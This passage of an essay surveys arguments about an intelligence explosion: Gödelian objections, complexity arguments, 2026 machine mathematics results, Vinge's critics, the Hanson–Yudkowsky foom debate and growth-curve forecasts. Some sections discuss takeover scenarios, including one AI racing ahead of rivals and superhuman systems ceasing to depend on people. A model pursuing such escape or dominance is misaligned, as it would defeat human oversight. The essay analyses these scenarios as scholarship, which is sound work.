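The standard reply is that step 3 is wrong. The philosopher Hilary Putnam made this reply to an earlier version of the argument in 1960. Gödel's reasoning shows only that if F is consistent, then G is true, and the machine can prove that conditional statement too. To conclude that G is true, the person has to know that F is consistent. That may be easy for a small system, but F in this argument is whatever system matches all of a person's mathematical ability, and nobody has written it down. Mathematicians have misjudged far simpler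 systems. Gottlob Frege was about to publish the second volume of his work on the foundations of arithmetic in 1902 when Bertrand Russell wrote to him that his axioms led to a contradiction.

A person could therefore be a machine of this kind, with a Gödel sentence of their own that they cannot establish. The philosopher C. H. Whiteley illustrated this in 1962 with the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence." Everyone except Lucas can see that it is true and assert it without contradiction, but this does not show that they have a superior kind of mind.

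Good joined this dispute in papers including "Gödel's Theorem Is a Red Herring" (1969). A machine can add G to its axioms. The stronger system has a new Gödel sentence, which the machine can also add, and so on. Lucas believed that a person can always go one step further than the machine. Good replied that continuing beyond infinitely many steps requires naming ever larger infinite numbers. No fixed procedure names all of them, and people run out of names just as machines do.

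Roger Penrose, a mathematical physicist at Oxford, tried to repair the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). He granted that individual mathematicians make mistakes, but thought that as a community they correct those mistakes and reach truths beyond reasonable doubt. If a computer program produced those truths, he argued, mathematicians should in principle be able to recognise it as reliable, and Gödel's theorem would then apply. He concluded that the brain must depend on some undiscovered physics that no computer can imitate. Few logicians accept this. People can be sure of each theorem they have checked without being able to certify the whole process that produces their beliefs.

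Even a sound version of the argument would only slightly weaken the case for an intelligence explosion, because an engineer can design an excellent computer without proving a Gödel sentence.

Gödel's work does raise one difficulty for self-improvement, which Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) described in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. A cautious machine might build a successor only after proving that the successor reasons reliably. Gödel also showed that no consistent system of the kind he studied can prove its own consistency, or that of a stronger system containing it. The machine could therefore approve only successors that reason from weaker axioms than its own. It could avoid this limit by testing its successors instead, as human engineers do, but it might then miss a fault. The difficulty is serious for anyone who wants a guarantee of safety, but it would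 hardly hinder a less careful machine.

### Landgrebe and Smith on complex systems

Jobst Landgrebe, an AI entrepreneur, and Barry Smith, a philosopher, offered a different impossibility argument in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022). They wrote that human intelligence comes from a complex system, a brain and body in constant exchange with their surroundings. Such a system keeps changing its own structure, and small differences in circumstances can alter what it does next, so no equations can predict its behaviour well enough to reproduce it. Because a computer can run only what somebody can express in mathematics, they concluded that nobody can build human-level intelligence on one.

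Clarke had answered part of this in 1968, when he said in Playboy that aeroplanes fly better than birds though engineers build them from very different materials. A machine does not have to model the brain to do what the brain does. Landgrebe and Smith expected this reply and argued that human behaviour, above all conversation, is just as unpredictable as the brain that produces it, so machines would not master conversation either.

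Their book came out in August 2022, about three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Language models now hold long conversations on almost any subject, and their designers never had to write equations for the person speaking. The models produce something a person could reasonably have said. This is much easier than predicting exactly what a given person will say, which may well be impossible. Landgrebe and Smith can argue that this is not real mastery, but then they need to name a task that the machines cannot do.

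Part of their case still holds. If some systems are too complex to predict, a superintelligence could not predict them either. It might be no better than a good weather service at predicting whether it will rain on a particular day next year. This would limit what the machine could achieve, but it would not prevent anyone from building it.

### Davis and Hersh on mathematics as a human activity

In *The Mathematical Experience* (1981), Philip Davis, an applied mathematician at Brown University, and Reuben Hersh, of the University of New Mexico, described mathematics as something people do together. They thought it was poorly described as a body of truths, which is how Lucas and Penrose had treated it when they asked whether a machine could reach all of those truths. In one chapter, a philosophy student asks a mathematician what a proof is. The mathematician first gives the textbook definition,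 a chain of formal steps from axioms, and then admits that nobody writes proofs like that. In practice, he says, a proof is an argument that convinces people who know the subject.

Davis told a newspaper that the book grew out of his dissatisfaction with "needless and futile attempts to establish mathematical knowledge as infallible" (Hinds, 1986, *Phil Davis and the Mathematizing of America*). He and Hersh were struck by how much mathematics there was, and gave an estimate of 200,000 new theorems a year, far more than anyone could read.

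Davis and Hersh also discussed Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken's 1976 proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries have different colours. The proof relied on a computer to work through well over a thousand cases. *The Mathematical Experience* includes the reaction of a mathematician who was delighted by the news because he expected a beautiful new idea. When he learned how they had done it, he decided that it could not have been a good problem after all.

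Their second book, *Descartes' Dream* (1986), is about the use of mathematics to run people's lives. Davis listed examples for Hinds, among them school grades, IQ tests, insurance, elections and computer dating. He objected to the idea that these numbers are simply there, like gravity, because people put them there and can decide to have fewer of them. The reviewer for the Wilson Quarterly (1987) took the book's theme to be that people too readily trust mathematics to make their judgements objective. Davis thought schools could teach much less of what he called "manipulative" mathematics, since computers could do it, and spend the time on how mathematics affects people.

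None of this is an argument about machines that design better machines, though one essay in *Descartes' Dream* takes up the claim that "the computer thinks". Any objection to Good has to be inferred from Davis and Hersh's view of mathematics. If mathematics is what a community of people understands and accepts, a machine that produces correct proofs faster than anyone can read them adds little to it. Mathematics could then grow only as fast as people can learn, and an intelligence explosion that depended on human understanding would be slow.

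Good's intelligence explosion does not require human understanding. A better processor runs faster whether or not anyone understands why, and machines could check one another's work. Davis and Hersh's view therefore supports an objection much like Weizenbaum's, that people would lose something by letting the explosion happen, but it gives little reason to think the explosion won't happen.

### Machine mathematics in 2026

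These arguments were hard to test while computers did little original mathematics, but that has changed quickly. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level problems that Epoch AI, a research institute, uses to test AI models. When Epoch launched it in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 per cent. Epoch then corrected many faulty questions across its FrontierMath tests, and in June 2026 it published a revised set of 43 in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on the revised set in September. It then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the test saturated, according to QbitAI's report *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The two scores are hard to compare exactly because the questions changed, but that change is unlikely to account for most of the rise.

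OpenAI has also claimed new results. On 8 September it announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that carries a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. On 6 October, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, it published 722 manuscripts by a model it has not released.

Many of the manuscripts come with proofs in Lean, a computer language in which a program checks every step. OpenAI acknowledges that those without Lean proofs could contain errors, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026). Klainerman (2026), a mathematician who works on the equations of physics, points out in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* that someone still has to confirm that the statement Lean checked is the one the authors meant to prove. He cites a paper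 by Alexander Bastounis, Fabian Circelli and Anders Hansen, who found discrepancies between OpenAI's written Navier–Stokes argument and the Lean version. If they are right, the Lean check does not establish that the written argument is correct. Klainerman nevertheless accepts that many of the claimed results are correct.

The results make the human advantage claimed by Lucas and Penrose look unimportant. If mathematical discovery depended on an insight that no computer can have, machines should have stalled well before research-level problems. The results do not logically refute Lucas or Penrose, since no number of theorems would show that a machine can see the truth of its own Gödel sentence. They count less against Landgrebe and Smith, who expected machines to do best at orderly subjects, because mathematics is one.

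Davis and Hersh's concerns now look much more practical. The 200,000 theorems a year they described came from mathematicians worldwide, while OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in a day. Klainerman complains that the papers do little to explain their main ideas or how they build on earlier work, so mathematicians must work this out for themselves. He also thinks the Navier–Stokes result teaches little about real fluids. The result concerns a version of the problem with a specially designed outside force, which the prize rules allow. His reaction resembles the disappointment that followed the four-colour proof fifty years earlier.

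Klainerman goes further than Davis and Hersh and argues directly against the explosion that Good and Vinge predicted. He says that proving theorems is only part of mathematics. In the nineteenth century Niels Henrik Abel proved that no general formula of the usual kind solves equations of the fifth degree. Évariste Galois then explained why by studying the symmetries of an equation's solutions, and his ideas changed the whole of algebra. Present AI systems improve at goals that people set for them, such as predicting the next word or writing faster code. Klainerman asks what goal would lead a machine to discover calculus or quantum mechanics. Until somebody answers that, he expects the new ideas behind major improvements in AI to come from people.

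Klainerman's objection has two good replies. Natural selection favoured animals that survived and had offspring, yet it produced brains that discovered calculus, so a simple goal can lead to abilities that nobody specified. Good's machine may also not need a new concept like Galois's. Designers can measure whether a new AI system is faster or more accurate than the old one, and a long series of ordinary improvements might produce a large gain. The objection is strongest if such improvements run out and only a new concept will help.

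Mathematicians disagree about whether machines will soon supply the concepts too. Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026, predicted in July that within a few years AI would be superhuman at mathematics, including inventing definitions and conjectures. Klainerman calls the prediction irresponsible. The 722 manuscripts cannot yet settle the disagreement, because the value of a new concept depends on what other people do with it, which can take decades to become clear.

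Mathematics also suits machines unusually well. A program can check a formal proof with little computation, so a model can fail thousands of times and learn from each attempt. But the designer of a new AI system often has to train it to learn whether the design is good, and for the largest models that takes months and is very expensive.

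## Replies to Vinge, and whether one machine could run away from the rest

Critics raised several practical obstacles to Vinge's singularity, including slow and expensive testing, in a 1998 discussion organized by the economist Robin Hanson. Hanson invited 34 people to comment and published the results online as *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (Hanson, 1998). Thirteen people sent comments, and Vinge answered them. Then, for two weeks in September, anyone could join in on the Extropians email list, a forum for people who hoped to extend and enhance human life through technology. Hanson had also invited Good, who did not send a comment.

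Most of the thirteen accepted that machines could reach human level. Vinge found this unusual because most people he had talked to doubted it.

Several commenters expected slower progress than Vinge did. Max More, a philosopher, predicted "a Surge, not a Singularity". He pointed out that people already have human-level intelligence and have not yet designed anything smarter, so he saw no reason why human-level machines should do it at once. Alexander Chislenko, an AI researcher, wrote that if programmers could model only an insect's intelligence, a computer a million times faster would give them "a lot of very fast insects". He also noted that futurists had extrapolated population, energy use, space travel and computing in turn, each time choosing the curve that was about to peak.

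Others disliked how people talked about the idea. Peter McCluskey thought the word "singularity" encouraged apocalyptic expectations and suggested "the transcendence" instead. David Brin, a science-fiction writer, compared the idea to earlier hopes of salvation through knowledge, though he still thought a singularity likely. Damien Broderick, who had written a book about it, was mostly sympathetic but wondered whether it was a "cargo-cult delusion". Mitchell Porter proposed sorting the scenarios by their assumptions. Yudkowsky went further than Vinge and wrote that the final stage could take a fraction of a second.

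### The resistive term

Gregory Benford, a physicist and science-fiction writer, argued that a "simple resistive term" can make any singularity non-singular, and that such a term always exists. In physics, a resistive term is the part of an equation that represents friction or drag. He was thinking of breakdowns, power failures and attacks by envious outsiders.

Hyperbolic growth shows what the term does. If the ability of the best machine, x, starts at 1 and grows at the rate dx/dt = x², then x = 1/(1 − t), which reaches infinity at t = 1. Subtracting a small resistance gives dx/dt = x² − 0.01x³. The resistance cancels only 1 per cent of the growth at the start, but it cancels half at x = 50 and all of it at x = 100, so x never gets past 100.

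| Level of x | Time without resistance | Time with resistance |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| 50 | 0.98 | 1.03 |
| 99 | 0.99 | 1.08 |
| Infinity | 1.00 | never |

If one unit of time is ten years, the machine with resistance takes about nine years to become ten times as able, and less than two more to come within 1 per cent of its ceiling. People living through those two years would see something very like Good's explosion. Good's conclusion that machines would leave human intelligence far behind does not require infinite ability. A machine a hundred times as able as its designers would be enough, if ability can be measured in this way.

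A resistance of 0.5x³ would stop growth at x = 2, which would be a real problem for Good's argument. The objection therefore depends on the size of the resistance, which Benford did not estimate. If the resistance grows only in proportion to x, x can still reach infinity, as it does at about t = 1.005 when dx/dt = x² − 0.01x.

Vinge replied that he had never meant that anything would become infinite. He disagreed with Benford about outsiders, because he expected superhuman beings to build their own infrastructure soon and stop depending on everyone else. In *Singularity* (Nielsen, 1998), part of the email discussion, the physicist Michael Nielsen suggested that a superintelligence might find a way around the resistance, and that any interruption might be temporary. He did think Benford had made one useful distinction, that a few people or machines might change very quickly while society as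 a whole changed slowly. Anyone who predicts a fast transition therefore has to argue for the two speeds separately.

### Software that lags behind hardware

Vinge took seriously the possibility that software would hold back progress. He imagined a "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", by which the effectiveness of software rises only with the logarithm of hardware power. Each doubling of hardware would then add the same fixed amount of effectiveness, so exponential progress in chips would produce only linear progress in what computers can do. He did not claim that this was true, and he admitted that he had no measure of "effectiveness". But in one of the fifteen email-list posts that Hanson put online (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998), he ranked the possible futures. He put a very fast takeoff first, and second a future with no singularity because people never learn to manage complex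 software.

Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and pioneer of virtual reality, thought software was already holding computers back. In *One Half a Manifesto*, Lanier (2000) argued that people who expected computers to take over the world by about 2020 had confused ideal computers with real ones. Ten years earlier, his laptop had needed about an hour to index his files for searching. His new laptop was far faster in every way, but took all night to do the same job.

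Lanier gave several reasons. In many problems, the work grows faster than the size of the problem. Comparing every file with every other, for instance, takes about a hundred times as much work when there are ten times as many files. The parts of a computer also improve at different rates, and disks had grown faster than the connections to them. Above all, software is brittle. It "breaks before it bends", so a small mistake can stop a whole program. Large programs also depend on old code that was never meant to work with the new code.

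He also applied this to self-improvement. Some of his colleagues thought that a neural network, given enough hardware, might have an insight and rewrite its own operating system. Lanier answered that in every known example, the parts of a system that change quickly cannot change much. Germs soon evolve resistance to a drug, but they would take a very long time to evolve into owls. He expected "a planet of helpdesks" if hardware kept improving and software didn't.

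Kurzweil replied in *One Half an Argument*, also on the website Edge, that Lanier suffered from "engineer's pessimism". He wrote that in 1985 many biochemists scoffed at a plan to transcribe the human genome in fifteen years, because they had just spent a year transcribing one ten-thousandth of it. The example shows that people who work on a problem every day can underestimate an exponential trend. But the genome has a known length, and nobody knew how much software had to improve before a machine could think.

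Later events mostly went against Lanier, who had been too pessimistic about programs that learn. Vinge had said he would bet on Murphy's Counterpoint if programmers went on engineering their systems step by step, but that a singularity was likely if the most powerful systems came from unpredictable, biological methods. Today's neural networks fit the second description fairly well, since their designers can't say in advance exactly what they will do. They are also less brittle. A language model can usually answer a misspelled question that an older program could not have handled.

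The claim of logarithmic returns has held up better. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI found that a language model's prediction error falls by a roughly constant fraction each time the computing used to train it grows tenfold. Equal improvements therefore need more and more hardware, unless somebody finds a better method.

### Predicting a world of superhuman minds

The commenters most often objected to Vinge's claim that nobody can see past the singularity. He had written that superhuman minds would be as far beyond people as people are beyond goldfish. Hanson replied that goldfish fail to understand people because they cannot think abstractly about anything. He argued that people can think abstractly and have theories of language, logic and computation that apply to minds very different from their own.

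Damien Sullivan, another commenter, compared people and superhuman minds to an old computer and a new one. The old machine is slower and has less memory, but the two are much more like each other than either is like a wristwatch. The comparison is true in principle but may not help much in practice. A person who checked one chess position every second could retrace one second of Deep Blue's reasoning, but it would take more than six years.

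Useful predictions may not require that kind of understanding. Hal Finney, a programmer, pointed out in the email discussion that a butterfly knows nothing of human society, yet it flees from people as it does other large animals, and is often right to. Similarly, a weak chess player can't predict a champion's moves but can predict who will win.

Nielsen added that predictability comes in degrees. Before the 1996 American presidential election, nobody could be certain that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but a Clinton win was far more likely than not. Science also rules out some futures. As far as physicists know, no machine, however intelligent, can send a signal faster than light or copy an unknown quantum state.

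The philosopher Nick Bostrom thought the unpredictability claim did harm, because if nobody could know anything about the world after the singularity, nobody would have a reason to steer towards a good outcome. He proposed to predict that world from the values of whoever ruled it. A superintelligence would arrange things to suit its values, which would come from its makers unless they made a serious mistake. That exception is large, because developers still can't reliably give an AI the goals they intend.

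Vinge kept his intuition that superhuman minds would be unknowable, but he was more confident of a milder claim, that progress would become "qualitatively less understandable" than in the past. He also conceded that the conscious part of a superhuman mind might be no deeper than a person's, with extraordinarily good intuition underneath. In *Singularity*, a post of 7 September 1998, Hanson accepted the milder wording. Nine days later he complained that by "singularity" Vinge seemed to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans".

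The critics had the better of this argument, but it has no bearing on whether machines will improve themselves or how fast.

### One project or a whole economy

Hanson cared more about speed. He thought people pictured a single engineer who keeps making itself 1 per cent smarter and finds the task no harder each time. He argued that an economist would expect something less dramatic, because a single improvement raises the level of output but does not by itself raise the growth rate. If faster thinking makes calculation cheaper and raises world output by 10 per cent, an economy that was growing by 3 per cent a year becomes 10 per cent larger and then goes back to growing by 3 per cent.

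Yudkowsky described a scenario in which the growth rate rises. Human-equivalent computers take two years to double the speed of computers. They then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on, until speed becomes infinite after four years. Hanson replied that the world's population had tripled since 1930 without a matching fall in the time computers took to double in speed. He also doubted that twice as many chip researchers would halve that time. Yudkowsky answered that he had meant the scenario only to illustrate feedback, and that it left out improvements in the quality of thought.

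Hanson accepted that growth might become much faster. In his June 1998 paper, *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, he suggested that the world economy might switch to a much faster kind of growth in about a century and a half. Ten years later he thought the economy might change as dramatically as it had in the agricultural and industrial revolutions. In a more recent passage, quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, he wrote that after a transition of roughly a decade the economy might double every few months instead of every fifteen years. An economy that doubled every three months would grow sixteenfold in a year.

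Hanson objects to the idea that one machine or project could produce such growth alone, because any single innovation is tiny compared with the world economy. More made a similar point in 1998, writing that a superintelligence would need money and the cooperation of people, companies and slower machines.

The Swedish researcher Anders Sandberg argued that a small group would find it hard to stay ahead. As knowledge grows, people have to specialise, so a large project needs experts from many fields. He guessed that the smallest group that could keep developing technology indefinitely is somewhere between a small nation and the whole world economy in size. He also pointed out that the United States built nuclear weapons first but could not control their development elsewhere. The obvious reply is that a superintelligence could copy itself and supply its own experts.

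### The Hanson–Yudkowsky debate

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued the question at length on the blog Overcoming Bias in late 2008. They debated it again in person at the trading firm Jane Street Capital in June 2011, according to Dai and Crowley in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute made the book from the exchange (MIRI, 2013). "Foom" is a nickname for a sudden local takeoff, in which one AI goes from modest ability to far surpassing everyone else within weeks or even hours.

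Yudkowsky began his case with evolution. A human brain is only about three times the size of a chimpanzee's and has much the same parts, but people have been to the moon. He concluded that fairly small changes in a mind's design can make an enormous difference to what it can do. People have improved their tools and institutions while their brains hardly changed, but an AI could improve the program that does its thinking, and then use the better program to improve it again.

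He compared this to a nuclear chain reaction. If every hundred improvements lead to 99 more, the process dies out, but if they lead to 101, it keeps growing, and after a thousand rounds the number of improvements per round is about 21,000 times as large. A project only slightly ahead of its rivals could reach that point first. He doubted that rivals could catch up by trading knowledge, because AIs with different designs would find it hard to use each other's.

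Hanson opened the debate with an imaginary company called UberTool. It claims to have found a set of tools that improve one another, and it asks investors to support it in secret until it is ready to take over much of the world economy. Hanson thought sensible investors would refuse. He compared UberTool to Douglas Engelbart's laboratory, which in the 1960s developed the computer mouse and early forms of linked and shared documents. Engelbart hoped each tool would help his team build the next. The tools were excellent, but other people adopted them, and the laboratory never pulled away from the rest of the industry.

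Hanson also thought that intelligence consists largely of many separate pieces of knowledge and skill, which no single insight can replace. A project that trades and copies such pieces should therefore do better than one that makes everything itself. The blogger Scott Alexander writes in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* that Hanson expected AI to develop as earlier technologies had. Gears made the steam engine possible, which in turn made the railway possible, and different people were responsible for each.

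| | Yudkowsky expected | Hanson expected |
|---|---|---|
| Source of progress | A few deep insights, then self-improvement | Many small improvements and much accumulated knowledge |
| Who makes it | One project, perhaps a small one | Many organisations that trade and copy |
| Warning beforehand | Possibly very little | Years of growing sales and faster economic growth |
| Result | One AI far ahead of everything else | A much faster economy, with gains spread unevenly but widely |

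Neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky foresaw how AI would develop. The leading systems come from large companies that sell access to them, and they need huge amounts of data and hardware, which fits Hanson's view. But one general method, training neural networks, replaced many specialised programs, which is closer to Yudkowsky's view. In 1998 Hanson had praised CYC, a project to enter common-sense facts into a computer by hand, but systems of that kind fell far behind neural networks.

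Yudkowsky has since admitted that AI became more general than he had described to Hanson, and did so earlier. He is confident of a takeoff once machines are well above von Neumann's level, and says he is less sure about anything below that. The behaviour of weaker systems is therefore limited evidence against his view.

### How long developers stay ahead

In the years when people still did most AI research, no developer kept the lead for long. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and it stayed ahead of its rivals for about a year. In March 2024 Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. During 2025 Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro each took first place there.

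Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were not far behind either. In September 2024 OpenAI introduced o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that roughly matched o1. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models were, on average, about three months behind the best models of any kind. A year earlier, using a different method, it had estimated the gap at about one year.

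Hanson's view predicts this. Methods spread as researchers publish papers and change jobs, and developers can also train their models on the answers of rival models. But public rankings leave out models that companies keep to themselves, like the one that wrote OpenAI's 722 mathematical manuscripts. A leading company could also stop selling access to its best model, so that rivals couldn't train on its answers.

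A short lead could matter much more once AI does most AI research. Suppose one developer is three months ahead when its machines take over the work and make its progress ten times faster. In the three months before its nearest rival reaches the same point, the leader makes as much progress as would previously have taken thirty months. The rival then speeds up too and remains three months behind, but three months now represents ten times as much progress.

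With hyperbolic growth the gap keeps widening. Take dx/dt = x² again, and let a second project follow the same curve 0.05 units of time later. The follower is at 6.7 when the leader reaches 10, and at 17 when the leader reaches 100. The follower could close the gap by copying if it can still get the leader's methods and has enough computing power to use them. Developers caught up this way within months when the leader was also moving at human speed, but a few months may be too slow if the leader moves ten times as fast.

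## Kurzweil's growth curves and the case that they level off

Whether a leading project can pull away from its rivals depends largely on the shape of the growth curve, and Kurzweil offered more data on that than anyone else in the dispute. In *The Singularity Is Near* he relied on a chart of milestones, from the early universe and the origin of life to the personal computer, and on measurements of particular technologies, above all the computing power that a dollar buys.

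### Milestones and computing power

Kurzweil built the chart from fifteen lists of the most important events in history. He plotted how long ago each event happened against the time until the next one. Both scales are logarithmic, and the points fall close to a straight line that slopes down towards the present. The gaps between events shrink from billions of years to decades. Kurzweil concluded that biological evolution and technology are one process that keeps speeding up.

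The computing series is firmer, because anyone can look up what a machine cost and how fast it ran. The economist William Nordhaus, who built a similar series, found in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017) that the cost of a standard computation fell at an average annual rate of 53 per cent between 1940 and 2014. Kurzweil thought the growth rate was itself rising, with computing per dollar doubling every three years in 1900, every two years around 1950 and every year around 2000. But his own later figures give a doubling every sixteen months from 2005 to 2023, so the doubling time has stopped shrinking, although growth is still exponential and very fast.

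The milestone chart has a different problem, which is that the choice of events can produce its straight line. Suppose someone lists one event from about a billion years ago, one from 100 million years ago, one from ten million, and so on down to ten years ago. The wait from each event to the next is nine-tenths of the earlier event's age, so the chart shows a straight line whatever the events were. People tend to make lists like this because they know recent history in more detail. A Roman scholar would probably have listed events closer together near his own time too.

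The straight line also implies faster than exponential growth. If each wait between events is a fixed fraction of the time left before some date, growth is hyperbolic, and infinitely many events occur before that date. Andrey Korotayev, a Russian scholar of long-run history, fitted a hyperbola to these milestones in 2018, and it reached infinity in 2029. He expected the pattern to break down around then, rather than produce infinitely many inventions.

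Critics sometimes confuse exponential growth with hyperbolic growth. In *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity*, the historian Michael Bess started from Kurzweil's estimate that another twentieth century's worth of technological change would take fourteen years, and the next seven. Bess kept halving the interval until, after fifteen steps and about 27 years, the same amount of change fitted into eight hours. He offered this as proof that exponential growth leads to absurdity, but only hyperbolic growth keeps halving the interval forever. Kurzweil said that the rate of progress doubles every decade. Under that rule, the first twenty years' worth of progress at the 2000 rate takes 12.5 years, and the next three such portions take 6.6, 4.5 and 3.4 years. The steps keep getting shorter, but infinitely many of them would still take infinite time.

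### Modis's S-curve

Kurzweil answered the charge of hindsight by pointing out that fifteen different lists agreed. Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecaster, had collected those lists. In *The Singularity Myth*, Modis (2006) wrote that all the data for the chart came from two of his own articles and that the lists were much less independent than Kurzweil claimed. Modis had made one list himself and added the dates to another, which came from the biochemist Paul Boyer. A third was a biology professor's assignment for his class, and the fifteenth was the average of thirteen of the others.

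Modis (2002) had already used this material to reach nearly the opposite conclusion. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, he combined 302 dates from thirteen lists into 28 milestones, from the big bang to the Internet. He assumed that all 28 were equally important, and defined a milestone's importance as the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next one. The complexity added is therefore I/ΔT, where I is the fixed importance and ΔT is the gap. A milestone followed by a 50-year gap adds twice as much complexity as one followed by a 100-year gap.

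He then fitted two curves to the results, an exponential and the bell-shaped curve that describes a logistic's rate of growth. The logistic fitted better, with a confidence level of 70 per cent against 30 for the exponential. Its midpoint fell around 1990, so by his account change had already begun to slow.

A confidence level of 30 per cent does not rule out the exponential, because a true exponential would produce a fit at least that bad about three times in ten. A direct comparison of the two curves favours the logistic more strongly, but only if the error bars are right. To cover the last hundred years, Modis relied mainly on his own list, and where he had only one date he arbitrarily assigned an average error.

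The bend in Modis's curve depends on the dates he gave the last three milestones. He put modern physics at about 1900, nuclear energy, DNA and the transistor at about 1950, and the Internet and the human genome at 1995. The gaps between them are about fifty and forty-five years, so the second is only slightly shorter. Adding the microprocessor of 1971 would split the second gap into two of less than twenty-five years and remove much of the evidence for a bend. Modis wrote in 2006 that the uncertainties were too great to take the fits seriously.

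Extending one curve over all of cosmic history also leads to strange results. Modis inferred from the symmetry of the logistic curve that the universe was about halfway through its life. In *Complexity growth patterns in the Big History*, Korotayev (2024) found that the growth of complexity slowed for a few billion years after the big bang, so one accelerating process probably does not cover everything. Kurzweil objected to Modis's measure because mass extinctions reduce complexity even while the gaps between milestones keep shrinking. Modis replied that complexity had always recovered and risen higher by the next milestone.

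The exponential fit predicted the next three milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, while the logistic fit predicted the next one in 2038. In an update twenty years later, Modis wrote that none of the exponential's three milestones had appeared. That judgment depends on what counts as a milestone, since someone else might choose the smartphone, or the gene editing and deep learning that took off in 2012.

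In *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, Modis (2026) now accepts AI as a milestone and dates it to 2023, between his two forecasts. He has refitted the curve to human milestones since the domestication of fire. It now peaks around the present, and he expects the next milestone in about 2050. The new date for the peak does little to confirm the old one, because a forecaster who kept fitting a peak to something still rising would also have to keep moving the peak forward.

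He also offers a cause. By his figures, world population grew fastest in 1997, and complexity follows about 25 years later, once the people born then are old enough to invent things. If he is right, human invention may well slow down. But his explanation gives no reason for machine invention to slow, because people can copy a working program without waiting a generation.

### Innovations per head

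Jonathan Huebner, a physicist at an American naval research centre, thought the slowdown had begun much earlier. In *A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation* (2005), he took 7,198 events since the Dark Ages from a published history of science and technology and divided the number in each year by the world's population. He fitted a modified bell curve to the results, and it peaked in 1873. He estimated from the area under the curve that technology had reached 85 per cent of its economic limit by 2004 and would reach 95 per cent in 2038.

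Huebner's method partly builds in its conclusion, because the area under a bell curve is finite and fitting one always produces a limit. He also divided innovations by world population, which grew 3.8-fold during the twentieth century, so the number of innovations could triple while the number per head fell. He acknowledged that the twentieth century produced more innovations than the nineteenth. An invention spreads to everyone however many people there are, so the total is the better measure of how fast technology advances. The number per head is more useful for judging how hard inventions are to find.

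Huebner thought his count understated the decline because the book lists 37 separate events involving space shuttle missions. His figures also agree closely with those in another book, Charles Murray's *Human Accomplishment*. The Adam Smith Institute's *Are we innovating less?* reports a correlation of 0.865 between them, although both sets of figures depend on what historians chose to include.

He checked the result against patents granted to Americans per head, which peaked in 1916. The rate had halved by 1985 but recovered to 75 per cent of its peak by 1999, as Reason (2005) reported. By 2019 it was around 500 patents per million people, compared with fewer than 400 in 1916. Changes in patent law make such comparisons unreliable, but the figures no longer show a decline.

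Other critics preferred to measure technologies directly. *Entering a dark age of innovation* (2005), a New Scientist report reprinted under that title in the magazine Arthur, cited rapid progress in genome sequencing against Huebner, along with telecommunications bandwidth, which was growing even faster than computer power. Huebner's curve also implied that innovation per person would fall below its highest Dark Age level in 2024. He warned against taking the exact year seriously, but few people would now consider the forecast close.

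Huebner allowed that the decline might instead come from people reaching the limits of the human brain, and he listed artificial intelligence among the inventions that might reverse it. His data would therefore be compatible with Good's intelligence explosion even if he was right about human inventors.

### Where the ceiling is

In *The Singularity Is Far*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson writes that Kurzweil knows every exponential eventually levels off into an S-curve, but expects present trends to continue until they reach the limits of physics.

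Modis had two answers to Kurzweil's idea that a new technology takes over whenever an old one levels off. Modis (2011), in *There will be no singularity*, wrote that growth is slow between one S-curve and the next. Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, added that a chain of small S-curves forms a large one, which also levels off. There are examples on both sides. Top speeds in aerospace stopped rising exponentially once rockets reached space, while DNA sequencing suddenly began improving several times faster, as a commenter noted in *Review of Kurzweil The Singularity Is Near*.

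The important question is how far away the ceiling is, and a little algebra shows why early data cannot answer it. Call the exponential E and the ceiling K. The logistic curve L that starts out as E is

L = KE/(K + E).

The logistic L falls short of its early exponential E by a fraction of E equal to (E − L)/E. This simplifies to E/(K + E), which equals L/K, the fraction of the ceiling K that the logistic has reached.

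| Share of the ceiling reached | Shortfall below the exponential | Early doubling times left until the halfway point |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 10.0 |
| 1% | 1% | 6.6 |
| 10% | 10% | 3.2 |
| 25% | 25% | 1.6 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 |

(Modis gives 11.1 per cent instead of 10 in the third row because he divides the gap by L, not by E.)

When a quantity is at 1 per cent of its ceiling, a forecaster would need measurements accurate to better than 1 per cent to notice that it is falling short of an exponential. In practice it is harder still, because the forecaster has to estimate the exponential's growth rate from the same data, and a slightly lower estimate hides much of the shortfall. By the time the shortfall is obvious, the quantity may be close to half its ceiling. If it initially doubles every two years, it takes little more than six years to go from 10 per cent of its ceiling to 50.

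This counts against anyone who confidently extends an exponential, and equally against a sceptic who says that growth must level off soon, because a curve at 1 per cent of its ceiling looks almost the same as one at a millionth of its ceiling. Every trend in this dispute will almost certainly level off eventually, but Good's machines could far surpass human intelligence well before then.

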